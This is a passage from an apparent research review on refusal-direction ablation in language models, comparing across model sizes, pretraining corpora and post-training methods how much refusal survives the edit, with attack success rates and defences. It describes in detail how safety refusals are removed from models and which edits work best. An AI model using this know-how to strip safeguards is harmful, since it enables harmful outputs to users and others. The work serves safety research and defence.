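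## Whether the refusal left after ablation grows with model size

The three explanations differ on why larger ablated models are more cautious, but all of them depend on model size having an effect. So far the evidence for that effect is Failure-First's series of four models, whose labels are in doubt. Other researchers have ablated models of many sizes, and their results can show whether the effect is general.

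Most of these studies counted refusals but not warnings, so their results are most relevant to the leftover-circuitry view, which predicts that larger models refuse more often after ablation. The stylistic view predicts more warnings but no more refusals, and the pretraining view is compatible with either result.

### Comparisons within a model family

Models from the same family share a developer and usually much of their training, so comparing them is the fairest way to test the effect of size. Arditi and colleagues ablated five families with at least two sizes each. They plot refusal and safety scores for all 13 models but give exact values only for Llama-3 8B. Ablation lowered its refusal score from 95% to 1% and its safety score, the share of replies a classifier judged safe, from 97% to 15%.

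They give exact figures for more sizes on two other measures. The first is the log-odds of a refusal after ablation, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that the reply opens with one of the model family's usual refusal words. A value of 0 means P is 50%, and −4.6 means it is 1%. The table also converts the log-odds to probabilities. The second measure, reported only for Qwen and Llama 2, is the attack success rate on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts.

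| Ablated model | Refusal log-odds | Chance of a refusal opening | Attack success, no system prompt | Attack success, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.4 | 1.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 0.5% | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | −5.1 | 0.6% | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.4% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | −5.3 | 0.5% | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.4 | 1.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% |
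| Llama 2 70B | −4.6 | 1.0% | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | −9.7 | under 0.01% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.8 | 0.04% | – | – |
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | under 0.01% | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | under 0.01% | – | – |
| Yi 6B | −6.7 | 0.1% | – | – |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | under 0.01% | – | – |

In four of the five families, the largest model has higher refusal log-odds than the smallest. This is weak evidence of a trend, because at least four families would show it about 19% of the time if size made no difference. No model has more than a 1.5% chance of opening with a refusal, partly because the researchers chose each model's direction to make that chance as low as possible on the same prompts.

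The attack success rates were measured on new prompts. Without a system prompt, Qwen showed no sign of growing more resistant with size, and its largest model complied slightly more often than the other two. In Llama 2, the success rate fell by 19 points between 7B and 13B, too much to attribute to chance, but it didn't fall further at 70B. Some of the failed attacks may have been useless answers rather than refusals.

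In Llama 2, attack success falls more steadily with model size when the models have their default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. The prompt cut the success rate by 72% at 7B, 89% at 13B and 93% at 70B. One plausible reason is that larger models follow written instructions better. Llama's prompt made little difference to Qwen at 7B or 14B, and attacks on the ablated 14B model still succeeded 78.0% of the time. Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 system prompts on the two 7B models. Success rates averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. A system prompt can therefore create an apparent size effect in one model family while barely affecting another.

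All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, well before Qwen3.5. In more recent work, Young edited the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models in the same ways and tested both on the same 972 harmful prompts. The unedited models refused at similar rates, 72.1% and 76.8%. Three edits based on refusal directions left the 7B model refusing 20.6%, 13.8% and 12.2% of the prompts, and the 32B model refusing 47.4%, 3.9% and 42.7%, respectively. Two of the edits left far more refusal in the larger model, but the other left less, so testing only one edit could have suggested that the remaining refusal either rises or falls with model size.

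Of three sizes of Gemma 4, which Google released in April 2026, the middle one was the most compliant after ablation. In an unreviewed blog post, *The most-jailbroken open Gemma 4 model*, gustipardo tested publicly available versions ablated with the same script. Each model answered 100 harmful prompts in seven languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the replies as compliant, partial or refused.

| Gemma 4 model | Parameters | Compliance before ablation | Compliance after ablation |
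|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | about 2.3B | 4.1% | 42.9% |
| E4B | about 4.5B | 10.7% | 68.1% |
| 31B | 31B | 13.1% | 64.4% |

These are strict success rates, with partial answers counted as non-compliance. The strict rate fell with size in the Failure-First series, but in Gemma 4 both larger models complied far more often than the smallest. The 3.7-point gap between E4B and 31B could easily be chance. Each model's 700 replies were to the same 100 prompts in seven languages, and 31B complied more often than E4B in three of those languages. The 25-point rise from E2B to E4B is too large to dismiss as chance.

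Ablation increased compliance by at most 41 points in any of the seven languages at E2B and by at least 55 points in every language at E4B. The post suggests that ablation works best on E4B because its refusal directions are the most alike across languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.31 in E2B and 0.27 in the 31B model. The deleted direction came from English prompts, so it should transfer best where the languages' directions are similar. But this can't be the main reason for the larger increase at E4B, because ablation was less effective at E2B even in English.

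The smallest model, E2B, may also just be less capable. The post says that E2B still refuses most harmful requests after ablation, but the post's rates don't separate refusals from partial answers. A weak model that tries to help but gives only part of the answer would therefore look resistant to ablation.

### Models with up to a trillion parameters

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, July 2026) covers the widest range of sizes. The three researchers work at Cracken AI, a company that wants models willing to help with authorised security testing. They edited 24 open models from ten developers, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and conclude that susceptibility to the edit depends on the model and not on its size.

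Their clearest examples support this. The edit lowered refusal by 22.8 percentage points in Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but left it unchanged in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, refusal fell by 38.9 points in the 8B model and by only 1.4 points in the 14B model.

They found that the method of safety training predicted susceptibility best. Refusal fell by a median of about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It usually fell by 5 to 8 points in models trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. Architecture mattered less. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many MLPs but uses only a few of them for each token, were more resistant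 on average than dense models.

The ranking of these predictors is uncertain. All six GRPO models belong to Qwen3, so their resistance could come from something else in how Alibaba develops them. Qwen3 8B and 14B are both dense models trained with GRPO, so neither the training method nor the architecture explains why one lost so much more refusal than the other.

The study's classification also suggests some relationship with size. Hadetskyi and colleagues class each model as highly susceptible, partially susceptible or resistant. Nine of the 12 smallest models are highly susceptible, compared with three of the 12 largest. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. However, this result is sensitive to how one model is classified. The inventory lists Llama 4 Maverick as partially susceptible, but its refusals collapsed according to the text.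 Moving it to the highly susceptible class raises the figure to about 10%.

Even if the relationship is real, size may not be the cause, because seven of the 12 largest models use a mixture of experts, compared with two of the 12 smallest. The two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are both in the high class, so a very large model isn't necessarily resistant.

These figures also don't show how much refusal a full ablation would leave. The researchers edited at most 30% of each model's layers and aimed to remove only refusals about cybersecurity. They also classified models by how far refusal fell rather than how much remained. A drop from refusing 95% of requests to 60% is larger than a drop from 40% to 10%, but the first model would still refuse six times as often as the second. The researchers add that other tools can remove refusal from the models they call resistant, though those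 tools remove it across all subjects.

They also report that in trillion-parameter models the refusal signal is spread widely across layers and experts, so editing a few middle layers is no longer enough to remove it. This is still compatible with the finding that size matters little, because spreading the signal out weakens a partial edit much more than a complete one.

Suppose each model has a refusal signal of 10 before the edit and refuses if at least 4 remains. If the edited layers supply 8 of the 10 in a small model, the edit leaves 2 and the model complies. If they supply 3 in a large model, the edit leaves 7 and the model refuses. Editing every layer would reduce both signals to zero if all the layers write along the deleted direction. Training and architecture could also affect how much of the signal the edited layers supply, so a large model may be easier to edit than a small one.

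Refusal seems to be spread widely through smaller models too. In a comparison of nine models, editing layers throughout the network reduced refusal by up to about 70 points more than editing only the layers with the strongest refusal signal. The models with the largest gaps included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as well as Kimi K2. The study does not report how much individual experts contribute to refusal, so its evidence that refusal is spread across experts is less direct than its evidence about layers.

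### How much refusal varies at the same size

Models of about the same size can differ greatly in how much refusal is left after ablation, and a size effect would have to be distinguishable from those differences. Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs to test whether newer models are harder to ablate. The main results are averages across the edits based on refusal directions. In the table, positive numbers mean that the newer model refused more.

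| Older and newer release | Parameters | Difference before editing (points) | Difference after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.8 | 32B and 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 | 27B and 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 | 32B and 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | 22B and 24B | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 | 7B and 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

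The two OLMo models come from different releases but have the same nominal size and number of layers, and they refused almost equally often before ablation. Afterwards, the newer model's refusal rate was 37 points higher, so something other than size can raise the refusal that remains. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 pair, the smaller model had more refusal left.

Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The editing software searches partly at random for the best settings, so Young ran it a second time on the two smallest models. Remaining refusal changed between the two runs in all ten combinations of model and edit, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The 95% interval for the OLMo increase is 22 to 52 points. This interval accounts for the variation between runs, assuming that edits to the larger models vary as much as edits to the 4B and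 7B models.

The reason for the OLMo increase is unknown. Young mentions work on a 1B OLMo 2 model in which training on refusals with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove with a single direction. Young did not check whether this happened in the 32B models.

Remaining refusal varies even more when researchers edit one model in different ways. Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before editing. It still refused between 40.4% and 90.1% after edits based on refusal directions, but only 0.6% after an edit that didn't use a refusal direction. Depending on the method they chose, someone studying size could therefore find that this model is very resistant to ablation or that it has almost no refusals left.

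Editing can remove most refusal from large models too. Young's best edits of Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B still refused 14.0% and 10.8% of the prompts, but edited versions published by other people refused only 1.4% and 0.7%. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that public "uncensored" versions of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 refuse 0% to 20% of requests, depending on the subject. The refusal left after any one edit is therefore an upper limit on how much must remain.

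Young's results also include one Qwen3.5 model, the 4B, which refused 88.5% of the prompts before editing and between 18.0% and 73.8% after edits based on refusal directions. In the Failure-First series, the model of about this size refused roughly 8% of requests both before and after ablation. Different prompts probably account for much of the gap, because Failure-First used attacks designed to get past refusals and Young used mostly plain requests. Since the Failure-First model refused so few requests before ablation, its refusal rate shows little about what ablation removes.

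### What else changes with size

Larger and smaller models often refuse at different rates before ablation. Suppose ablation removes 80% of refusals from two models that originally refused 95% and 50% of requests. The first still refuses 19% and the second 10%, although ablation worked equally well on both. Young therefore also calculated the share of its original refusals that each model kept. The increase in OLMo was still large by this measure, at 43 percentage points, but none of the other four pairs showed a change that clearly exceeded run-to-run variation.

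Training and architecture tend to change with size too, as they do across the six Llama models in the 24-model study. The 1B, 3B and 8B models are all highly susceptible, while the 70B, 109B and 400B models are partially susceptible or resistant. This difference may not be due to size alone, because the models come from four releases, Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4, and the two largest use a mixture of experts while the others are dense. Smaller design differences can matter as well. Correcting one edit for output normalisation lowered remaining refusal by 4 points in Gemma 2 27B and by 20 points in Gemma 4 31B.

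An edit may also remove refusal more completely in some models than in others. Hadetskyi and colleagues calculated separate refusal directions for six subjects in five models. The cybersecurity direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, so deleting it would leave between 51% and 69% of the signal along each of them. If larger models separate subjects more sharply, an edit based on the same prompts would be less complete in them. Because refusal directions differ by subject, the measured refusal rate also depends on the test prompts. After the cybersecurity edit, Kimi K2 refused 7% of the researchers' own cybersecurity prompts but 51% of the cybercrime prompts from public benchmarks.

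Differences in competence can make resistance seem to grow or shrink with model size, depending on the measure. A small model's useless answers count as non-refusals, which makes it look less resistant by refusal rate, but they also count as failed attacks, which makes it look more resistant by attack success rate.

These results give no good reason to expect a model to refuse more after ablation just because it is larger. The log-odds from 2024 and the classes in the 24-model study don't rule out a modest increase with size, but it would be small compared with the differences between releases and between edits. Failure-First's counts also show no steady rise in refusals, since the ablated 9B model had none. Hedging did increase in that series, but none of the other comparisons measured it separately at different sizes.

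## Whether what is learned in pretraining is inherently hard to remove

Failure-First's main explanation depends on the claim that ablation can't remove what a model learned in pretraining, because pretraining spreads it too widely. Comparing finished chat models can't test this, since they differ in post-training as well as pretraining. A better test would be to ablate models of the same size that differ only in their pretraining corpus. Research on safety pretraining has produced models that nearly meet these conditions.

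### How developers build safety into a pretraining corpus

Safety pretraining puts safety material into the corpus instead of leaving it to post-training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used it to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5, then changed the corpus in four ways:

- Filtering: the model learns only from web text with a score of 0.
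- Rewriting: a language model rewrites harmful text so that it explains the danger or the context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- Refusal dialogues: the most harmful texts become conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The speakers often have personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so the model reads refusals from many kinds of people. Some of the dialogues also become articles with a moral lesson.
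- Harm tags: a special marker flags harmful passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can steer it away from continuations that make the marker likely.

Together, these changes reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not fall, though the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

### Ablating models with different pretraining corpora

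Agnihotri and colleagues ablated refusal in six 1.7B models from this project, whose training corpora contain different kinds of data, and in four ordinary chat models. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation, and ChatGPT-5 labelled whether each reply was a refusal. The models rarely refused harmless prompts both times. The table shows how refusals of harmful prompts changed in the six 1.7B models.

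| Pretraining corpus | Effect of ablation on harmful-prompt refusals |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Refusals fall |
| Safe text only | Refusals fall |
| Safe and rewritten text | Many refusals become answers, although this model refused the most before the edit |
| Safe and rewritten text with harm tags | Refusals stay high and change little |
| Safe and rewritten text with refusal dialogues | Refusals fall less than with rewriting alone |
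| All four ingredients | Refusals change least, and the model still refuses most harmful prompts |

The last four rows are the most informative because they compare rewriting alone with rewriting plus tags, rewriting plus dialogues, and rewriting plus both. Adding either tags or dialogues made refusal more durable, and adding both made it the most durable. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several ingredients spreads safety cues across the model's representations, so that deleting a single direction removes fewer of them.

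That is close to Failure-First's explanation, but the experiment counted refusals and did not measure how widely anything was spread. It also does not support the paper's related claim that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. None of the six models had refusal dialogues without filtering and rewriting, and the model with all three held up better than the one with only filtering and rewriting.

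The differences between models are also uncertain. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Agnihotri and colleagues give no error bars, citing the expense, and they tested only one training run of each recipe with one edit. Repeating the same edit can give a different result. In Young's comparison of five pairs of models, only one difference after direction-based edits clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Because all six models are the same size, the experiment can't test whether larger models protect pretrained safety better.

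The full recipe may also owe some of its durability to post-training. In the names of the published model files, it has a later version number than the other five, apparently for the data used in instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training does affect SafeLM's behavior. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts on tests of excessive caution. When they gave the same base model their own post-training instead, it refused 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often.

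The ordinary chat models raise another doubt. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most refusals of the four, while Qwen3 14B lost none. Hadetskyi and colleagues also found the same Qwen model highly resistant to their own, partial edit. Either a model can keep its refusals without this kind of pretraining, or the edit missed the refusal mechanism in Qwen. If it missed the mechanism in Qwen, it may have missed it in the six safety-pretrained models too.

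### Whether the edit was aimed at refusal

As the paper describes it, the edit removes a direction that may have little to do with refusal. Agnihotri and colleagues recorded activations on harmful and harmless prompts at one layer, then subtracted each class's mean from the activations in that class. They pooled the results, found the first principal component, which is the direction along which the points vary most, and deleted it.

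Subtracting each class's own mean removes the difference between the class means, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (5, 1) and (5, −1), and two harmless prompts have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The class means are (5, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is (5, 0), which lies along the first axis.

After the subtraction, the harmful points become (0, 1) and (0, −1), the same as the harmless ones. All the remaining variation is along the second axis, so the first principal component is (0, 1). Deleting that direction from the original activations leaves both harmful points at (5, 0) and both harmless points at (0, 0). The gap between the classes is still 5, so a later layer that uses that gap to trigger refusal would be unaffected.

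The problem extends beyond this example. Adding the same vector to every harmful activation shifts their mean equally, so the centred points don't change. The procedure would therefore choose the same direction regardless of how far apart the two classes were or which way the gap between them pointed.

Subtracting one common mean from all four points would have worked. The common mean is (2.5, 0), so the points become (2.5, ±1) and (−2.5, ±1). Their variance is 6.25 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the first principal component is now the direction that separates the classes. Descriptions of the two procedures would differ by only a few words, so the text may misstate what the researchers did. Their released code should show which mean it subtracts.

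Some results suggest that the edit did affect refusal in at least some models. Llama 3.3, GLM-4 and the standard version of SmolLM2 all refused less after it, whereas deleting random directions usually changes behaviour very little. If the description of the edit is accurate, the direction of greatest variation within the classes must overlap with the refusal direction in those models. This could happen if some harmful prompts trigger refusal much more strongly than others.

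But the overlap could differ between models. If the deleted direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the refusal direction, the edit leaves 19% of the refusal signal, compared with 91% at a similarity of 0.3. Harm tags or refusal dialogues might change which direction varies most within each class, perhaps by making the model represent topics or document types more distinctly. The edit would then miss the refusal direction, and the model would look robust even if the usual difference-of-means edit could easily remove its refusals.

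The paper's formula also deletes the direction at a single layer, so later layers could write it back into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues deleted theirs at every layer. For both reasons, the ranking of the six corpora may partly reflect how well the edit worked on each model rather than how firmly pretraining had established refusal.

### Values that outlast refusals

Minder and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the test. They pretrained five 3B models on a corpus of 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. For three of the models, they added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents, split evenly by token count between harmful and harmless ones. In each comment, an imagined assistant reacts to the text according to a constitution, a written set of values. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for one model, only in a final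 stage for another, and in both for the third. Of the other two models, one was trained on the ordinary corpus and one on the corpus without its harmful documents.

Minder and colleagues then deleted the refusal direction from each model's residual stream. Resistance to harmful requests collapsed in all five models and fell most in those trained on the comments. The researchers suggest that better safety training may give a model a sharper internal representation of harm, which is easier to find and remove. Agnihotri and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about safety pretraining.

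These models may have lost more only because attacks succeeded less often against them before ablation. For example, if ablation raises the attack success rate from 10% to 80% in one model and from 40% to 80% in another, the first rises by 70 points and the second by only 40, but both models end up equally easy to attack. The scoring could also exaggerate the collapse, because most of the benchmarks counted an attack as successful if any one of five replies complied. A model that still refused 80% of the time would fail such a test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Even so, the result is no evidence that safety material in pretraining protects refusals from ablation.

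Two tests of values gave a different result. In one, the model picks which of four answers complies with the constitution. In the other, it responds to moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI that discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug should report them. Ablation lowered scores on both tests, but the two models trained on the comments from the beginning still scored higher than the others. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that values lie deeper than refusals and are harder to remove.

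The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The edit deleted a direction associated with refusal, and a model's choice between two actions may never have depended much on that direction. The values could survive because nobody tried to delete them. To show that they are hard to remove, the researchers would have to calculate directions for the values, delete those, and find that the model's choices hardly changed.

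Failure-First's explanation requires values to survive only the usual edit, the deletion of refusal, rather than every possible edit. Minder and colleagues' results support this, since something their models learned in pretraining did survive that deletion. But whatever survived would also have to produce warnings, and they did not test for those. They inferred the models' preferences from the probabilities assigned to each option, partly because models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

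Another of their experiments does show moral content from pretraining appearing in an assistant's replies. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, retrained each model and gave it prompts that called for that article. The model that had read the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The model trained on the ordinary corpus never cited them.

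A similar process could bring warnings from ordinary web text into a chat model's replies, but this experiment's conditions were unusually favourable to it. Each comment in the corpus followed the same marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, so the model had already learned to associate that marker with moral commentary. Safety notices on web pages have no such connection to the assistant. When Minder and colleagues trained the models on ordinary post-training data that didn't match the comments, much of the benefit in the moral dilemmas disappeared.

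They also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. The first few percent greatly improved resistance to harmful requests, but the scores on values hardly changed. In these models, then, refusal depended heavily on post-training, while the values came mainly from pretraining.

The influence of the early comments also seemed to grow with scale. Minder and colleagues compared models trained on comments throughout pretraining with models trained on them only at the end. The first group's advantage in the moral dilemmas rose from about 4 percentage points at 1.7B parameters to 19 points at 3B, and its advantage on the harder constitution questions rose from about 7 to 14 points. But the smaller models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of longer training. None of these models had been ablated, and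 the early comments gave no growing advantage in resisting jailbreaks.

Introducing safety data earlier may help for other reasons. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares 1.7B models trained with different schedules of safety data, using classifiers to measure how well their activations separate safe from unsafe text. Minder and colleagues cite it as evidence that earlier interventions produce more robust models. But better separation doesn't necessarily protect a model from ablation, because someone ablating refusal can estimate the difference between harmful and harmless activations more accurately when they lie farther apart.

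### Safety judgements inside the pretraining text

Another way to build safety into pretraining is to train the model to judge what it has just read. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into segments of up to 100 words and inserted a "safety reflection" after each one, labelling it "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. After each "Unsafe" label, they added an end-of-text token. A model trained this way can learn to monitor its own writing and stop when it produces something harmful.

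In one experiment, 1.7B models were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and the base models were then asked to complete harmful text. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time after ordinary pretraining, 2.92% after pretraining with safety reflections, and 1.01% when each reflection also included a short hint connecting it to neighbouring text. Pretraining alone can therefore teach a model a useful safety behaviour.

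The behaviour did not carry over to the chat model by itself. Li and colleagues compared versions with reflections in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. The table shows how often the chat models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker supplies the opening words of the reply. In the second, a search program adds text to the request to make compliance more likely.

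| Stages with safety reflections | Compliance when the attacker starts the reply | Compliance with optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Including reflections in pretraining made no difference against the first attack unless post-training used them too, and the model with reflections only in pretraining did worse against the second. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two kinds of training text. The model may still have been able to reflect, but ordinary post-training was enough to stop it from using that ability effectively. Learning a behaviour in pretraining, even over 100 billion tokens, evidently does not make it permanent.

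These results don't show what ablation would do. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker could use or fine-tune the model only through its developer's service, which rules out direct changes to its activations. Deleting the refusal direction might leave the safety verdicts intact, since the model is judging text rather than answering a request when it gives them. But if the verdicts and refusals depend on the same representation of harm, ablation could disable both.

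Li and colleagues also trained models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Training on reflections in both pretraining and post-training gave the best protection at every size. Among models trained on reflections only in post-training, the larger ones were much better at recognising harmful text, though they did not fully match those trained on reflections in both stages. Larger models seem able to learn more about harm from a limited amount of post-training data, which makes it harder to assume that their additional caution comes from pretraining.

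### Fine-tuning and the return to pretraining behaviour

Much of the evidence that pretraining has lasting effects comes from fine-tuning, which can undo safety training even when the new data are harmless. According to Li and colleagues, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain this by treating training as data compression. In their analysis, fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used a billion, further fine-tuning would disturb the effects of safety training about 1,000 times as much as those of pretraining. The model would then drift back towards its pretraining behaviour.

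This kind of drift can't explain Failure-First's results, because it happens when a model is trained further, and ablation involves no training. The drift also usually makes models less safe. Returning to its pretraining behaviour would make a model more cautious only if it had been more cautious before the later training. Some base models refuse harmful requests, but usually less often than the chat models built from them.

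Safety material in pretraining didn't reverse the effect in Minder and colleagues' five models. When the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, the success rate for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Including safety comments from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the new data brought the rate back to about 2%. As with ablation, the models trained on the comments from the start still scored higher on values than the others, although their scores fell too.

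Li and colleagues found more protection, but only under favourable conditions. When they fine-tuned models on harmful requests and answers, reflections learned in both pretraining and post-training lasted longer than those learned in post-training alone. In this test, the developer could add about 30 of its own examples to the new data and prompt the model to begin each reply with a reflection. Without those measures, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5%. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, it rose from zero to 20.75%.

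Maini and colleagues also report a benefit from starting early. When a model had learned to associate a harm tag with harmful text only through fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on harmless data broke the association. But such results may not apply to ablation, which removes refusal differently. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model reproduces new examples, so it can weaken many mechanisms at once. Ablation removes only what lies along a chosen direction, so the model can still use everything else.

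A model could withstand ablation but not fine-tuning, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 4, and ten perpendicular directions each contribute 1 to that signal. Ablating one direction leaves 9, so the model still refuses, but fine-tuning that weakens every direction by 70% leaves 3, so it complies. Now suppose a second model with the same threshold has a signal of 10 along a single direction. Fine-tuning that halves the signal leaves 5, so this model still refuses, but ablating the direction leaves zero, so it complies.

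Young's literature review includes a case like the second model, in which researchers tested defences designed to protect Llama 3.1 8B from harmful fine-tuning. These defences gave little protection against ablation, which succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against the defended models and 99% of the time against the undefended one.

### Dangerous knowledge and attempts to remove it

Maini and colleagues give a more general reason to think that pretraining leaves lasting traces. They cite research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular information. They argue that "alignment is *not* unlearning" and that once a model has absorbed unsafe information, removing it is difficult and may be impossible.

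The success of ablation is evidence that what is learned in pretraining is hard to remove. An ablated model can give harmful instructions without any further training, so safety training can't have erased the knowledge behind them. Young describes a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which left intact a model's ability to produce toxic text and taught the model to bypass it.

If later training often hides pretrained knowledge without deleting it, knowledge about harm should be durable too. A model trained on thousands of warnings about a poison will probably retain the information that the poison is dangerous after its refusal direction is ablated. This supports Failure-First's claim that representations of harm remain, but it doesn't show that they influence what the model writes. A fact counts as recovered if the model can state it when asked, whereas a warning appears only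 if something leads the model to mention the danger unasked.

Unlearning research also covers attempts to remove specific information that a model has already learned. Developers can avoid having to remove information by keeping it out of the pretraining corpus. Li and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, among others, that filters pretraining data to suppress dangerous capabilities, such as those that could contribute to biological risks. Information the model never learned can't appear after ablation, because the edit adds none.

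Filtering is hard because a model can infer what the corpus leaves out. Li and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of invented drugs and health effects. They treated statements about which drug causes a given harm as dangerous and kept them out of a small model's training data, but allowed statements about which harm a given drug causes. The model could still infer the dangerous statements. It gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests when an attacker wrote the start of its reply, and to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

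Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the dangerous statements as warnings worked less well than deleting them, and the model gave harmful answers to 43% and 62% of requests in the same two tests. The warnings still included which drug caused which harm, which gave the model the facts it needed to answer.

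Filtering can therefore change the results of an ablation test for reasons unrelated to refusal. A model without the relevant knowledge might comply but give a useless answer, which some graders would count as a failed attack. Low attack success after ablation would then reflect ignorance. Filtering could also remove much of the text from which the model might have learned to recognise danger, so it might add fewer warnings than a model trained on the full corpus.

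### Post-training that makes refusal survive ablation

Even if refusal clearly survived ablation, that wouldn't show it came from pretraining, because developers can produce the same result after pretraining. Young reviews several methods that leave the pretraining corpus unchanged, including extended-refusal training, which spreads the refusal signal over more of the reply. In models trained this way, ablation lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without the defence.

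Another method deletes the refusal direction during safety training and rewards the model for refusing anyway. After this training, attacks that delete the direction succeeded 10% of the time on Llama 3 8B, down from 53%. A related method deletes the direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals. This reduced attack success by about 95%.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is at least 4, and its refusal direction supplies a signal of 6. Deleting that direction reduces the signal to zero, so the model complies. Training that penalises this compliance encourages later layers to use another source of information about harm. They might read it from the third coordinate in the earlier toy model, which the edit left unchanged, and write a new signal of 5 along a different direction. The model would then refuse again, even with the original direction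 deleted.

The information in that coordinate could well come from pretraining, but post-training taught the model to use it for refusal. Whether the surviving refusal comes from pretraining or post-training would then have no simple answer. An ablation test would show only that the refusal survived, and couldn't distinguish this model from one that had learned both the information and its use in pretraining.

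Refusal can survive ablation without being widely spread through the model. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training moved one 7B model's refusal representation to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions. Other defences add decoy signals that distort the refusal direction calculated by someone editing the model. In Llama 3 8B, they reduced one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%. The refusal mechanism in such a model might be easy to delete once found.

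Post-training also affects how refusal works even when it isn't designed to defend refusal against ablation. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three methods: imitation of example replies, imitation of examples that include reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation. Training on the examples with reasoning produced a distinctive refusal computation in all three models. Model architecture separately affected the internal structure of refusal and how reliably the researchers could steer it.

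The goal was a method that would keep refusal from depending on a few fragile components, preserve general ability and still allow small, targeted corrections to safety behaviour, but none of the three methods compared did all of this. The comparison shows that models with the same pretraining can compute refusal differently after different post-training. If Alibaba changed its post-training between the smaller and larger Qwen3.5 models, that alone could have changed how much caution survived the edit.

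## Experiments that would tell distributed representations from leftover circuitry

The same cautious reply can have different causes, so comparing the replies of finished models won't settle which explanation is right. Researchers would have to look inside ablated models and control how those models are trained. The table lists the results each explanation predicts for five diagnostic tests. Four trace the source of caution in a model that still refuses or warns after ablation. In the fifth, a factorial experiment, researchers train new models to test whether safety text in the corpus makes that caution grow with model size.

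| Test | Representations from pretraining | Leftover circuitry | Cautious style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration: disable more and more components | Caution fades gradually, and the chosen components matter little more than random ones | Caution collapses once a few components are off | Disclaimers fade on harmless but sensitive subjects too |
| Self-repair: freeze the later layers, then let them respond | Many layers each make up a little of the loss | A few later components make up much of the loss, especially in larger models | Disclaimers don't depend on the refusal signal, so there is nothing to repair |
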